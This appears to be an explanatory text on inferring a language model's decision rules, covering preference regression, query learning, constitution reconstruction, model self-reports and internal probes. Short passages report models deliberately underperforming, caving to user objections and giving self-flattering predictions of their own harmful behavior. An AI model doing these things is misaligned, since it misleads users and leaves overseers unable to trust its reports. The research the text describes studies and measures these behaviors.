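$$P(A) = \sigma\left(\sum_i w_i\,(x_i^A - x_i^B)\right) \qquad\qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $x_i^A$ is the amount of feature $i$ in summary A, and $w_i$ is the feature's weight. Suppose clarity, scored from 0 to 1, has a weight of 2, and length, in hundreds of words, has a weight of −1. If A scores 0.5 higher on clarity and is 40 words longer, the sum is 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.4 = 0.6. Since $\sigma(0.6)$ is about 0.65, the model should choose A about 65% of the time.

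In practice the researcher starts with the model's choices and uses a program to find the weights that make them most probable. If A is always the summary shown first, adding a constant to the sum also measures the model's bias toward the first option.

The ratio between weights is easier to interpret than their size. With weights of 2 and −1, an extra 0.1 of clarity makes up for 20 extra words. Weights of 1 and −0.5 describe the same trade-off, but a model with those weights would answer less consistently, choosing A only 57% of the time. A difference between two models' clarity weights can therefore reflect how much clarity matters to the choice, how consistently each model answers, or both.

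Psychologists have long used regression to recover the unstated policies of experts, a method they call policy capturing or judgment analysis. Dhami and Mumpower (2018), in *Kenneth R. Hammond’s contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*, trace it to Hammond's work on how people combine pieces of information in clinical judgments. *Application of Judgment Analysis to Interrater Comparisons* gives an example with two nurses, whose predictions of infants' future performance it relates to the infants' scores on a behavioral scale. The regression gives a set of weights for each nurse, which a researcher can then compare. (The two nurses had assessed different infants, so the example illustrates the calculation without establishing a difference between them.)

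Weights become unreliable when features are correlated. If every summary that is 0.1 clearer than its rival is also 10 words longer, weights of 2 and −1 make exactly the same predictions as weights of 1 and 0, or 5 and −4, and more data of the same kind won't help. A correlation of 0.9 still makes the margin of error of each weight about 2.3 times as wide, so the researcher would need about five times as many judgments to get the same precision. With few judgments, a weight close to zero is also poor evidence that the judge ignores the feature.

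*Measuring the importance of cues in policy capturing* notes that the usual measures of a feature's importance often disagree when features are correlated. It recommends the raw weight, the expected change in the rating for one more unit of the feature, because this shouldn't change when the correlations do. That holds only if the regression includes every feature that matters; otherwise, the weights of correlated features absorb some of the missing feature's effect. A researcher can't choose the infants a nurse sees, but can write inputs for a language model in which clarity and length vary independently.

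A regression with one weight per feature also assumes that each feature has the same effect regardless of the others. The invented island ratings from earlier break this assumption, since a long distance lowered the rating by 0.5 outside an island and by 1.3 inside one. An ordinary regression on those four ratings would estimate a drop of 0.9 everywhere, which is wrong in both cases. Each prediction would be off by only 0.2, so the fit might look acceptable, but the rule would omit the island effect the linguist was looking for.

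If a rule depends on two conditions holding together, the researcher can add a feature that equals 1 only when both hold. But ten features give 45 possible pairs and 120 possible triples, so the researcher has to decide which combinations are plausible enough to include.

### Counting the possible rules

A logical rule gives a verdict for each combination of features, so the features' effects don't have to add up. Suppose a model's refusals depend on whether a request contains an alarming word, whether it has a harmful purpose and whether it names a real person. These three yes/no features make 2³ = 8 kinds of request. A rule assigns "refuse" or "answer" to each kind, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Each judgment about a new kind of request eliminates half of the remaining rules, and eight judgments leave just one.

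Those eight answers cover every kind of request, however, so the researcher has listed all the answers without predicting any. With ten features, a complete list already requires 1,024 answers. There are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules, and ten answers still leave 2¹⁰¹⁴. For any untested kind of request, exactly half of the remaining rules lead to a refusal. The ten answers therefore don't help predict the next one unless the researcher has some reason to prefer certain rules to others.

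Researchers usually prefer simple rules. Suppose they consider only rules that use at most two of the ten features, joined by "and". There are 202 of these: two that give the same verdict to everything, 20 that depend on the presence or absence of one feature, and 180 that depend on two. Telling them apart takes at least eight yes/no answers, because seven can distinguish only 128 rules. The preference for simplicity removed nearly all of the 2¹⁰²⁴ rules before the model answered anything. If the model's real rule is more complicated, the researcher may find no candidate that fits, or one that fits the tested requests by luck.

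### Choosing the next input

The most useful input is one on which the remaining rules disagree. Suppose a model has refused a request that contained an alarming word and had a harmful purpose. At least four simple rules explain this:

| Candidate rule | Word and purpose | Word only | Purpose only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse alarming words | Refuse | Refuse | Answer | Answer |
| Refuse harmful purposes | Refuse | Answer | Refuse | Answer |
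| Refuse only if both are present | Refuse | Answer | Answer | Answer |
| Refuse if either is present | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Answer |

Another request with both features, or one with neither, would not eliminate any of the four rules, because they all make the same prediction. A harmless request with an alarming word eliminates two of them whatever the model does, and a harmful request in neutral words then decides between the other two.

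Real models don't always give the same answer, so it is safer to use each answer to adjust the odds between rules than to eliminate a rule outright. If the model follows its rule 90% of the time, one answer favors the rules that predicted it by nine to one. A second matching answer raises this to 81 to one if the errors are independent, which is more likely when the second request is worded differently.

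People often choose their tests badly. Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a rule. The students had to discover the rule by proposing other sets of three numbers and learning whether each set fit. They were told to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident. One student proposed 8-10-12, 14-16-18, 20-22-24 and 1-3-5, learned that they all fit, and announced that each number was two more than the last. The real rule was any three numbers in increasing order.

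Only six of the 29 students announced the right rule first. The others usually tested sets that fit their guess, and those tests could not expose the mistake, because any numbers that go up by two also go up. Even 6-4-2 would not have helped, since it breaks both rules. To eliminate the guess, a student had to try something like 1-4-9, which breaks the guess but fits the rule. Wason compared the sets that students proposed with the reasons they had given. The ratio of conflicting sets to agreeing sets averaged 1.79 among students who were right first time and 0.24 among those who announced a wrong rule first.

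Three students repeated a rejected rule in different words. One said that the middle number was the average of the other two, and later that the third number was the second plus the difference between the first two, which is the same rule. Anyone comparing two candidate rules should first check that they differ on at least one input.

Language models make similar mistakes. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 80 games like Wason's, with more varied rules and up to 45 rounds of guessing and testing. Three of the models ran both with and without step-by-step reasoning, making eleven configurations. In all eleven, the model ran more tests that fit its current guess than tests that contradicted it. Success rates ranged from 6% for the smallest model without reasoning to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and configurations that tested more contradicting cases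 tended to succeed more often.

Jhaveri and colleagues then tried two instructions that had helped people. The first was to propose numbers that were the opposite of the last set in some respect. The second was to look for two rules at once, one for the sets that fit and one for those that didn't. Across the six configurations with reasoning, these instructions raised average success from 42% to 56%. Without reasoning, the results were mixed.

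Badly chosen tests weren't the models' only problem. Turning on reasoning raised one Qwen model's success rate from 33% to 41%, even though its ratio of contradicting to fitting tests fell from 0.50 to 0.14. These models are also weaker than current ones. Still, a researcher who has a model write test inputs for a judgment probe has good reason to ask for cases that could prove the current guess wrong.

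Testing only examples that don't fit the guess would also be a mistake. Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha argued in 1987 that a test that fits the guess can refute it when the real rule is narrower. If the guess is "increasing numbers" and the rule is "increasing even numbers", then 1-4-9 fits the guess but gets a "no". In both situations, the useful test is one for which the rival rules predict different answers.

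### Asking about inputs and asking about rules

The number of questions needed to find a rule depends on which kinds are allowed. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) distinguishes several. A membership query asks about one case. If the unknown rule is which poker hand beats which, the query might ask whether a pair of twos beats a pair of jacks. An equivalence query proposes a complete rule, such as "a hand wins if it contains two or three cards of equal value". The reply either confirms the rule or gives a counterexample, a case the rule gets wrong.

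A judgment probe is a membership query, and membership queries alone can be very inefficient. If a model refuses exactly one of 1,024 kinds of request, finding that kind may take 1,023 queries. Equivalence queries don't help here if each one can propose only a single kind of request, because a wrong proposal rules out only that one kind.

Using both kinds of query is far more efficient for some common types of rule. Suppose a model refuses whenever a request contains any of several forbidden combinations of features, and adding a feature never turns a refusal into an answer. In Angluin's procedure, the researcher first proposes that the model refuses nothing. The first counterexample is therefore a request that the model refuses. The researcher removes its features one at a time, leaving each one out if the model still refuses and putting it back if it doesn't. The remaining features form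 one of the forbidden combinations. The researcher adds this combination to the proposed rule and asks for another counterexample.

Each removal creates a minimal pair, so this procedure is a systematic version of what linguists do by hand. With $n$ features and $m$ forbidden combinations, it takes at most $m + 1$ equivalence queries and $mn$ membership queries. For ten features and three combinations, that is at most four equivalence queries and 30 membership queries, even though there are 1,024 possible kinds of request. Keeping the number of queries this low depends on getting counterexamples. Angluin shows that if the only reply to a wrong proposal is "no", a rule with 20 features and 11 combinations can take at least 1,023 queries.

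No one can answer an equivalence query about a language model, because no one has the correct rule to compare the proposal with. Angluin instead suggests testing the proposed rule on random inputs and treating any wrong prediction as a counterexample. If a rule is wrong about at least 1% of inputs, the chance that it passes 300 random tests is at most 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A researcher who tests one proposal after another needs more tests for each new proposal than for the last, since every proposal is another chance for a wrong rule to pass.

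The guarantee covers only inputs like the ones sampled. If the model behaves differently when a request contains one rare phrase, random testing will probably miss the difference. Occasional wrong answers are less of an obstacle, at least in theory. Angluin and others later proved that several types of rule can still be learned efficiently when some answers are wrong.

### Principles in words

Weights and logical rules need a list of features to begin with. When a model chooses between two long answers to a question, the researcher may not know which features to list, and a language model can suggest some. In a training method called Constitutional AI, developers write a list of principles, known as a constitution, and an AI model judges responses by it. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, reverse this process. They start from recorded choices between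 pairs of responses and look for a constitution that would reproduce them. Their method has five steps:

1. A language model reads each pair with the recorded choice and proposes principles that would explain it, such as "select the more polite output".
2. A program groups principles that have similar meanings.
3. The program picks one principle at random from each group.
4. The language model applies each of these principles to the pairs and reports whether it favors the first response, favors the second or isn't relevant.
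5. The program discards principles that do not help to reproduce the choices or that rarely apply, ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect ones, and keeps the best few.

Findeis and colleagues first tested this on choices they had generated from known principles, such as preferring cats to dogs and lemon ice cream to raspberry. The constitutions were often close to the original principles. This is a simpler test than recovering a rule that researchers have trained into a model, because the known rule was in the data.

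For a more realistic test, they used people's choices from AlpacaEval, a collection of rated chatbot answers. GPT-4o reproduced these choices about equally well with and without a constitution, since it already had similar preferences. They therefore reversed all the choices, so that the worse answer counted as the better one. On new pairs, GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed choices without a constitution and 66% with one. The reversed test is better evidence that the principles contain information, because a model that relied on its own preferences would have failed it.

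A principle can predict people's choices without being the reason for them, as Findeis and colleagues acknowledge. In choices from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, the principle "select the response that is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" applied to 97% of pairs and predicted 57% of those choices correctly. People probably didn't want overly long answers, but longer answers may contain more of what they were looking for, which would be another example of the problem of correlated features. Different constitutions may also fit the same choices equally well.

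### One list of principles, two sets of verdicts

A constitution might have three principles: prefer the more accurate answer, the shorter one and the more polite one. If answer A is more accurate but B is shorter and more polite, a majority vote of the principles favors B, while giving accuracy priority favors A. The constitution doesn't specify how to combine its principles, so whoever applies it has to supply that part of the rule.

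Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, used six language models to extract principles from three collections of human choices, then applied the same principles in different ways. In one procedure, a language model read the whole list of principles and picked a response from each pair. In another, the model applied each principle separately and the majority decided. The two procedures agreed on only 73.4% of pairs.

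They reproduced 64.5% and 60.7% of the human choices, respectively. If their errors had been unrelated, they would have agreed on only about 53% of pairs, so the shared principles seem to constrain the verdicts. But in more than a quarter of cases, a person who read the list couldn't tell which response it favored without knowing how to apply it. The language model's own inconsistency may also explain some of the disagreement.

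To reduce the disagreement, Clifford and colleagues discarded principles that rarely applied or were often wrong. They also had a model rewrite borderline principles after showing it where these had succeeded and failed. Agreement between the two procedures rose to 78.4%. The majority vote now reproduced 64.6% of the human choices, almost as many as the language model with the full list (65.5%). This helps anyone who wants to check a rule, because they can inspect a majority vote but not how a language model weighs the principles.

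Models also interpret the principles differently. When two models agreed that one of the original principles applied to a pair, they agreed on which response it favored 72% of the time, and refining the principles hardly changed this. When a single model repeated its judgments, it agreed with itself 80.5% of the time. Much of the disagreement between models is therefore inconsistency within each model, but part of it comes from different interpretations of the same wording. A researcher who publishes a constitution should also report which model applied it and how the votes were combined.

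Clifford and colleagues' results for decision trees show that simplicity also depends on the form of the rule. A decision tree asks about one principle at a time, and each answer determines the next question. "Follow the majority of 29 principles" is a short sentence, and as a set of weights it is 29 equal numbers, but a decision tree that always gives the same verdicts needs at least 2¹⁴ = 16,384 endpoints. Researchers who look for the simplest tree will therefore tend to find rules in which a few principles take priority, even if the judge counts them all.

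### How much a stated rule leaves out

If a stated rule predicts 65% of a judge's choices, the rest might be random or might follow a pattern that the rule misses. One way to find out is to train a model directly on the choices and see whether it predicts them better than the rule does.

Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, made this comparison for human preferences in seven fields. They collected 2.8 million texts with a record of how people had received them, such as whether a conference accepted a paper, whether programmers adopted a piece of code and how many votes a joke got. They then built three kinds of predictor for each of 42 tasks:

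- One used only computer programs, which checked things like whether a code change made any tests fail.
- Another also used criteria written in words, such as "no stumbles read aloud", which a language model scored for each text.
- The full model learned directly from the texts and people's preferences, and could use the scores for the written criteria too.

Spangher and colleagues call the full model's advantage over the written criteria the articulability gap. They measured accuracy by AUC, where 0.5 is chance. The share of predictable preference that the criteria capture is then

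$$\frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{criteria}} - 0.5}{\text{AUC}_{\text{full}} - 0.5}$$

For votes on Reddit short stories, the criteria scored 0.665 and the full model 0.792. Measured from a baseline of 0.5, the criteria captured about 57% of the full model's gain (0.165 / 0.292), leaving a gap of 43%.

Written criteria captured at least 85% of the predictable preference in coding, mathematics, journalism and law overall, but 61% to 85% in humor, creative writing and academic peer review. On individual tasks, they missed up to 26% in mathematics and 28% in coding. Relative to the written criteria, programs did worst at predicting preferences in humor, but the criteria captured about 85% of the predictable preference in votes on jokes.

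The gap was smallest when experts picked the best work from a pool and largest when the public voted. Across 28 tasks, it tended to be larger when more people took part in each decision (correlation of 0.46).

A full model can also score higher by using cues unrelated to the quality being judged. In a set of captions from the *New Yorker*'s cartoon contest, the finalists had curly quotation marks and the other entries had straight ones or none. A simple classifier reached an AUC of 0.996 using such formatting. Spangher and colleagues searched every dataset for clues of this kind and removed or adjusted for those they found. This narrowed the gap for the Reddit stories but didn't close it.

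They also checked whether better criteria would close the gap. For the Reddit stories, going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the AUC from 0.607 to 0.665. They projected that further searching would raise it to at most 0.668, based on how many of the latest suggestions were new, much as ecologists estimate how many species they have yet to see. Better instructions and stronger judges didn't close the gap either.

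Spangher and colleagues suspect, but say they haven't shown, that some of the remainder is tacit knowledge, the philosopher Michael Polanyi's term for what people know but cannot tell. They identified the gap by ruling out other explanations, and language models proposed or collected all the criteria. No expert wrote criteria for the study, so an experienced editor might write better ones. The records are also imperfect, since citations partly measure attention and the adoption of code partly reflects a project's priorities.

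Some evidence also suggests that people can name part of what the criteria missed. Two annotators read texts that scored high with the full model but low on the criteria, and often described them as clear, surprising or new. A rule like "prefer new ideas" is easy to write down but hard to apply for a judge that sees one story at a time, whereas the full model had trained on thousands of others. For a quality like novelty, the gap between the full model and the criteria may be due more to which stories the judge has seen than to people's inability to describe the quality.

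## Whether a model can state its own rule

Asking a model to state its rule takes one question instead of the many needed to infer the rule from judgments. Linguists don't trust this shortcut with speakers. They accept a speaker's report that a sentence sounds bad, but they treat the speaker's explanation of why as an amateur theory that needs testing, because speakers can't observe the process behind their reactions.

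### How people explain their choices

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have much the same difficulty explaining their ordinary choices. They asked 52 shoppers which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. No one gave position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

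In another experiment, 81 students memorized word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later had to name a detergent. On average, such pairs raised the share of students who gave the expected answer, here "Tide", from 10% to 20%. The students could still recall the pairs, but when asked for their reasons they said things like "My mother uses Tide".

Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people answer such questions from general ideas about what causes what. To test this, they had students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, with or without a description of a messy crib. The description didn't change the scene's emotional impact, but 86% of the students who read it said it had increased the impact. Students who hadn't read the description predicted much the same effect, so the first group's reports were no more informative than guesses.

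Nisbett and Wilson deliberately looked for situations in which people would be wrong, and they admit that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the usual interpretations of the stockings case also misidentify what introspection is supposed to be about.

People report how they chose much more accurately when they weigh attributes that they can see. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had participants make 100 choices between homes described by nine attributes, then report how much weight they had given each one. On average, the reported weights correlated with those inferred from the choices at 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and at 0.57 in a study of movies. Other people who saw the same choices, and were paid for accuracy,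 estimated the weights less accurately, so the participants seem to have known something that the choices alone didn't reveal. But unlike a stocking's place on a table, every attribute was a sensible reason for the choice.

Language models show a similar pattern. In *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026), the reasons models gave for recommending hotels broadly matched the attributes that influenced their choices (rank correlations of 0.59 to 0.85). A hotel's position in the list accounted for 4.1% of the total influence, but models mentioned it in at most 0.7% of their reasons.

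### A test with a known answer

A model's report of its own rule is hard to check when nobody knows the true rule. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had models choose between options with four attributes and name the attribute that mattered most. A regression on earlier choices predicted 80% of new ones, but the attribute the model named had the most influence in the regression only 61% of the time. The regression may be wrong in some of the mismatches, and some of the matches may be luck, since a model that named any attribute on which its chosen option was better would often match the regression.

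Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, solved this problem with a planted rule, which is a rule that researchers train into a model so that they can score attempts to recover it. They invented preferences for 100 characters, each facing one kind of decision. Macbeth, for example, was always choosing between condos. Each decision involved five attributes, and a random number from −100 to 100 set the weight of each. The character preferred the option with the higher total

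$$U = \sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i x_i$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of attribute $i$ and $x_i$ is the option's value on it, adjusted to a common scale. The researchers then trained GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on 50 of each character's choices. The training examples never mentioned the weights.

After training, the models made new choices for every character, and a regression recovered the weights behind them. The models reported how heavily they were weighting each attribute in separate conversations, because a model that could see its own choices might work out the weights from them, as an outside observer would. The weights also had to be random, because a model could correctly guess a common preference, such as wanting a large condo, without knowing anything about itself. With random weights, a character such as Macbeth was as likely to prefer a small condo as a large one.

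Here are invented results for one character:

| Attribute | Planted weight | Weight inferred from choices | Reported weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor area | −80 | −70 | 10 |
| Ceiling height | 30 | 40 | 10 |
| Natural light | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| Quiet | −20 | −10 | 50 |
| Walkability | 50 | 30 | 20 |

Comparing the first two columns of numbers shows whether the model learned the preferences. The correlation between the last two columns, which shows how well it can report them, is 0.52. The model correctly reports that natural light is the most important attribute but misses the strong preference for a small condo.

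Reported and inferred weights had a correlation of 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. Reports from versions of the models without the training had correlations of 0.10 and −0.01 with the same inferred weights, so common sense can't explain the result.

Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models to report accurately by showing them the correct weights for half of the characters. On the other half, the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. Reports also improved for 100 new characters whose preferences the researchers had never trained, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini. These last figures are harder to interpret because the models had to imagine the new characters' preferences, such as what Jean Valjean would want in a cereal. The models could have used common sense for both the choices and the reports, and the training may have taught them to express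 it more precisely.

### Accurate choices before accurate reports

OpenAI doesn't let researchers look inside GPT-4o, so *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) repeated the experiment with open models. It used Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and again trained them only on choices. The training changed only an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a model while its original weights stay fixed.

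In the 32-billion-parameter model, accurate reports came long after accurate choices. Early in training, the weights behind its choices already correlated at 0.82 with the planted weights, but its reports correlated at only about 0.25 with the weights behind its choices. Three times as far into training, the first correlation had risen to 0.92 and the second to 0.83. A researcher who had tested the model only at the early point would have concluded that it couldn't report its preferences.

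The smaller Qwen models learned to choose about as well, but their reports didn't become accurate. In the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the correlation between reports and choices was negative, and Atkinson and colleagues can't fully explain why. Before training, all but the smallest model reported their preferences better than chance, probably because common sense shaped both their choices and their reports. Training on random preferences removed that advantage.

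The delay may not be general. In Google's Gemma 4, again only the large model showed both strong choices and accurate reports, but its reports either improved along with its choices or stayed poor. The delay also depends on how the researcher asks. When the large Qwen model could reason before answering, its reports were fairly accurate throughout training.

### Why an accurate report may still be a guess

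Suppose that training on Macbeth's choices changes how a model chooses condos and, separately, makes it describe Macbeth as someone who loves natural light. The description is accurate, but it doesn't come from the process that makes the choices. If further training changed the choices, the description might stay the same and become false. Nisbett and Wilson make a similar point about people, whose explanations are sometimes right only because their general theory happens to fit the case.

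Atkinson and colleagues distinguish a faithful report, which matches the model's behavior, from a grounded one, which also arises from the process it describes. A model whose reports are faithful but not grounded would be a "correct confabulator". Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that their results can't rule this out, because training on choices may have separately taught the model to report the right weights.

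To look for grounding, Atkinson and colleagues first examined where the model stored the preferences. The 32-billion-parameter model processes text through a series of 64 layers. When the researchers removed the adapter from successive layers, the version that reported its preferences accurately lost them five or six layers earlier than the version that reported them poorly. This suggests that a model can report a preference only if it is available early enough for the layers that produce the report to use.

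The researchers tested this idea on the 14-billion-parameter model, which had failed to report accurately when they trained all 40 of its layers. Training only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers made its reports much more accurate. Training only later layers left its reports unrelated or negatively related to its choices. This is stronger evidence than the comparison of early and late versions, because the researchers changed where the model could store the preferences and saw the reports change.

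Next, the researchers tested whether choosing and reporting used the same parts of the adapter. They trained 32 pairs of models, giving both models in a pair the same choices by one new character. One model started from the early version of the large model and the other from the late version. Both chose well, but only the one built on the late version reported accurately. For each model, the researchers estimated how much each part of the newly added adapter contributed to choosing and to reporting. They compared the two sets of estimates using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two patterns match exactly and 0 when they are unrelated. The average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones.

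These figures are estimates, so the researchers checked them by switching off parts of the adapter. They kept only the parts that mattered most for choosing and tested how the model reported, then kept only the parts that mattered most for reporting and tested how it chose. Models that reported accurately needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of the adapter's effect.

This is good evidence that accurate reports in these models come from the same source as the models' choices. But the two groups' similarity scores overlap, so the method can't yet show whether a particular model's report is grounded. The groups also differ in how long the underlying model had trained, which may have affected more than its reports. Atkinson and colleagues avoided that problem by comparing the 100 characters within the early version of the model. Characters with higher similarity scores tended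 to have more accurate reports, but the correlation was only 0.20 and barely distinguishable from zero.

### Stating rules and habits

Early models did badly at stating even very simple rules. In *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024) trained GPT-3 to sort strings of words by rules such as "contains the word 'lizard'". It learned ten rules well enough to classify over 90% of new strings correctly, including strings designed to mislead it. But when they asked it to state the rule, it failed all 200 times. After further training on correct explanations, it still never stated seven of the ten rules.

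For the three rules it applied best, GPT-4 stated the rule 72% of the time without special training. But its prompt contained labeled examples, so it could have inferred the rule from them, as any reader could. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) adds a check for such cases by applying the stated rule to the same objects to see whether it reproduces the model's own classifications.

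Broad habits may be easier for a model to report. Plunkett and colleagues built on an experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues, who trained models on examples of risk-seeking or risk-averse choices. The models then accurately described themselves as risk-seeking or risk-averse, although nothing in the prompt revealed the training. This accuracy too could be a side effect of the training. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) reports that models trained into harmful behavior rate themselves as more harmful, and that their ratings shift back after corrective training.

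Models rarely report more specific habits unless researchers train them to. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, gave models habits such as introducing errors only when asked to fix spelling. Qwen3 models with 0.6, 4 and 14 billion parameters all described such habits less than 10% of the time. The researchers then trained a single adapter to make many such models describe their habits. With the adapter, the smallest models described habits that were not in its training data 37.7% of the time, and the largest did so 77.3% of the time. The adapter also produces false confessions. In a test for models that deliberately underperform, models without that habit claimed something like it in 15.8% of their responses when using the adapter.

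Training a model to follow a rule can make it worse at stating the rule. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, Agarwal (2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters to avoid five ingredients, including garlic and butter. After training, it avoided all five for about 90% of dishes, up from 4%. When asked which ingredients it would avoid that a traditional chef would use, the model named an average of 0.48 of the five before training and 0.16 or 0.07 afterwards, depending on the training method. It also became much less likely to mention the ingredients when describing what a professional chef would use. The training had apparently made it less likely to write words like "garlic" in any context, including a list of things it avoids.

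### Whether a model knows itself better than others do

If a model's report draws on something inside the model, the model should have an advantage over outsiders, as the participants in Morris and colleagues' study did. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained each model to predict features of its own answers, such as the second letter or whether a number would be even. They also trained a second model on the same facts about the first. Llama 3.1 70B correctly predicted features of its own answers 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, did so for Llama's answers 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o scored 49.4% on its own answers, and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o's.

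Binder and colleagues suggest that the model internally works out its answer and then identifies the requested feature. That would explain why the models failed to predict features of longer answers, such as the sentiment of a movie review they would write. It would also mean that the model can predict its judgment without having access to the rule behind it, like a speaker who can imagine how a sentence would sound but can't explain why it sounds that way.

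The advantage may also arise simply because models predict similar models better than dissimilar ones, and every model is most similar to itself. For judgments about grammar, Song and colleagues found no advantage beyond this effect of similarity. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that models predict themselves better because the predictor and its target have the same learned concepts, but argues that this doesn't show any explicit awareness of their own processing.

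Predicting what would change an answer comes closer to knowing the rule. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), a Qwen model without training for this task correctly predicted only 10.3% of the answers that a hint in the prompt would change, mainly because it seldom expected the hint to matter. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested more varied changes. For example, Gemma 3 misdescribed a piece of code in 26 of 30 answers, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed two variables from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". Training made models better at predicting how such changes would affect their own behavior, even on prompts from a source not used in training. Karvonen and colleagues do not claim that the models do this by introspection.

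Some evidence suggests that a model can explain its own behavior better than outsiders can. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its behavior helped to predict that behavior more than explanations by models from other families did, even when the other models were stronger. The comparison doesn't fully rule out similarity as the cause, since models from other families are also less similar to the model being explained.

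*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested whether models know which situations make them misbehave. Across nine tests, twelve models predicted how often they would do things like abandon a correct answer when a user objected. When the models saw only a description of the situation, their predictions had almost no correlation with their behavior (0.04). Seeing the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24. But when Blandfort and Pawar asked the same models about "capable AI agents in general", the answers predicted each model's behavior at least as well (0.28). The leading models in the study were no better at identifying which tendencies were their own.

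The two questions form a minimal pair because only the subject changes. The only consistent effect of asking a model about itself was that the answers became more flattering. For harmful behaviors, models predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Anyone who asks a model for its rule can run the same comparison. If the two answers predict the model's judgments equally well, the self-report adds nothing specific to that model.

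## Looking for the rule inside the model

The rule "refuse harmful purposes" can predict a model's refusals without describing what causes them. When the model's weights are public, a researcher can look for the cause more directly by checking whether the model represents harmful purpose and whether changing that representation changes its refusals.

### Training and testing an internal classifier

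As a language model reads a text, each of its layers turns every token into a list of numbers called activations. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the list has about 4,000 numbers. An internal classifier is a simple formula that predicts a property of the text from them. To train one for grammaticality, a researcher runs labeled sentences through the model and records the activations $h$ at the end of each. A program then finds weights $w$ and a constant $b$ that make

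$$P(\text{grammatical}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

high for the grammatical sentences and low for the others. This is logistic regression again, with activations in place of features like clarity and length. The language model itself doesn't change. The weights define a direction, and the further a sentence's activations lie along it, the more grammatical the classifier rates the sentence.

With thousands of weights, a classifier can succeed by learning quirks of its training sentences. He, Nie and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects*, checked for this by training a classifier with each sentence's activations replaced by random numbers. They multiply the real classifier's score by $2(1 - r)$, where $r$ is the score of the classifier trained on random numbers. A score of 0.95 stays the same if $r$ is 0.5, but drops to 0.76 if $r$ is 0.6. This control can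 catch sentences that appear in both the training and the test data, but not a word that gives the answer away, because random numbers contain no information about words. A classifier's success is more convincing if it also works on errors unlike those in its training data.

### Classifiers for grammaticality

Wang and colleagues trained on crude errors and tested on subtle ones. They took 50,000 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal* and Project Gutenberg books, then damaged them by inserting or deleting up to five words or shuffling five neighboring words. For example, "Have you been reading Spencer?" became "you reading Spencer Have been?" The damage didn't always make a sentence ungrammatical, but Claude Opus 4.6 accepted only about 6% of a sample of damaged sentences.

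They trained classifiers for six base models with 1 to 9 billion parameters and tested them on BLiMP, whose errors are more like "The cats annoys Tim". Comparing string probabilities gave the right sentence in 75% to 80% of pairs, and the classifiers gave it in 80% to 88%. The gain ranged from almost nothing for OLMo 3 to 13 points for Gemma 2 9B. The classifiers helped more when the sentences weren't paired, raising the AUC (where 0.5 is chance) from about 0.6 with string probability to between 0.71 and 0.79.

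The comparison somewhat favors the classifiers, because they learned from tens of thousands of labeled examples and string probability used none. The classifiers beat string probability by 12 to 23 points on pairs testing words like "ever", but in all six models they did worse than string probability on ellipsis, where a sentence leaves out words that the reader can supply.

The classifiers don't seem to be measuring plausibility. They were worse than string probability at scoring "The actor won the award" above "The actor won the battle". Both sentences are grammatical, so a measure of grammaticality shouldn't favor either. The classifiers' scores also correlated only weakly with string probability on BLiMP (0.23 to 0.31).

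Without further training, the classifiers trained on English for four of the models also worked to some extent in Swedish, Dutch, Italian, Russian, Japanese and Chinese. On unpaired sentences, they matched or beat string probability in every language. For Gemma 2 9B, the classifier's AUC was 0.83 in Swedish and 0.67 in Chinese, compared with 0.66 and 0.58 for string probability. String probability did better on Dutch minimal pairs, by 2 to 9 points. Classifiers trained on other languages transferred less well, possibly because English dominates the models' training text.

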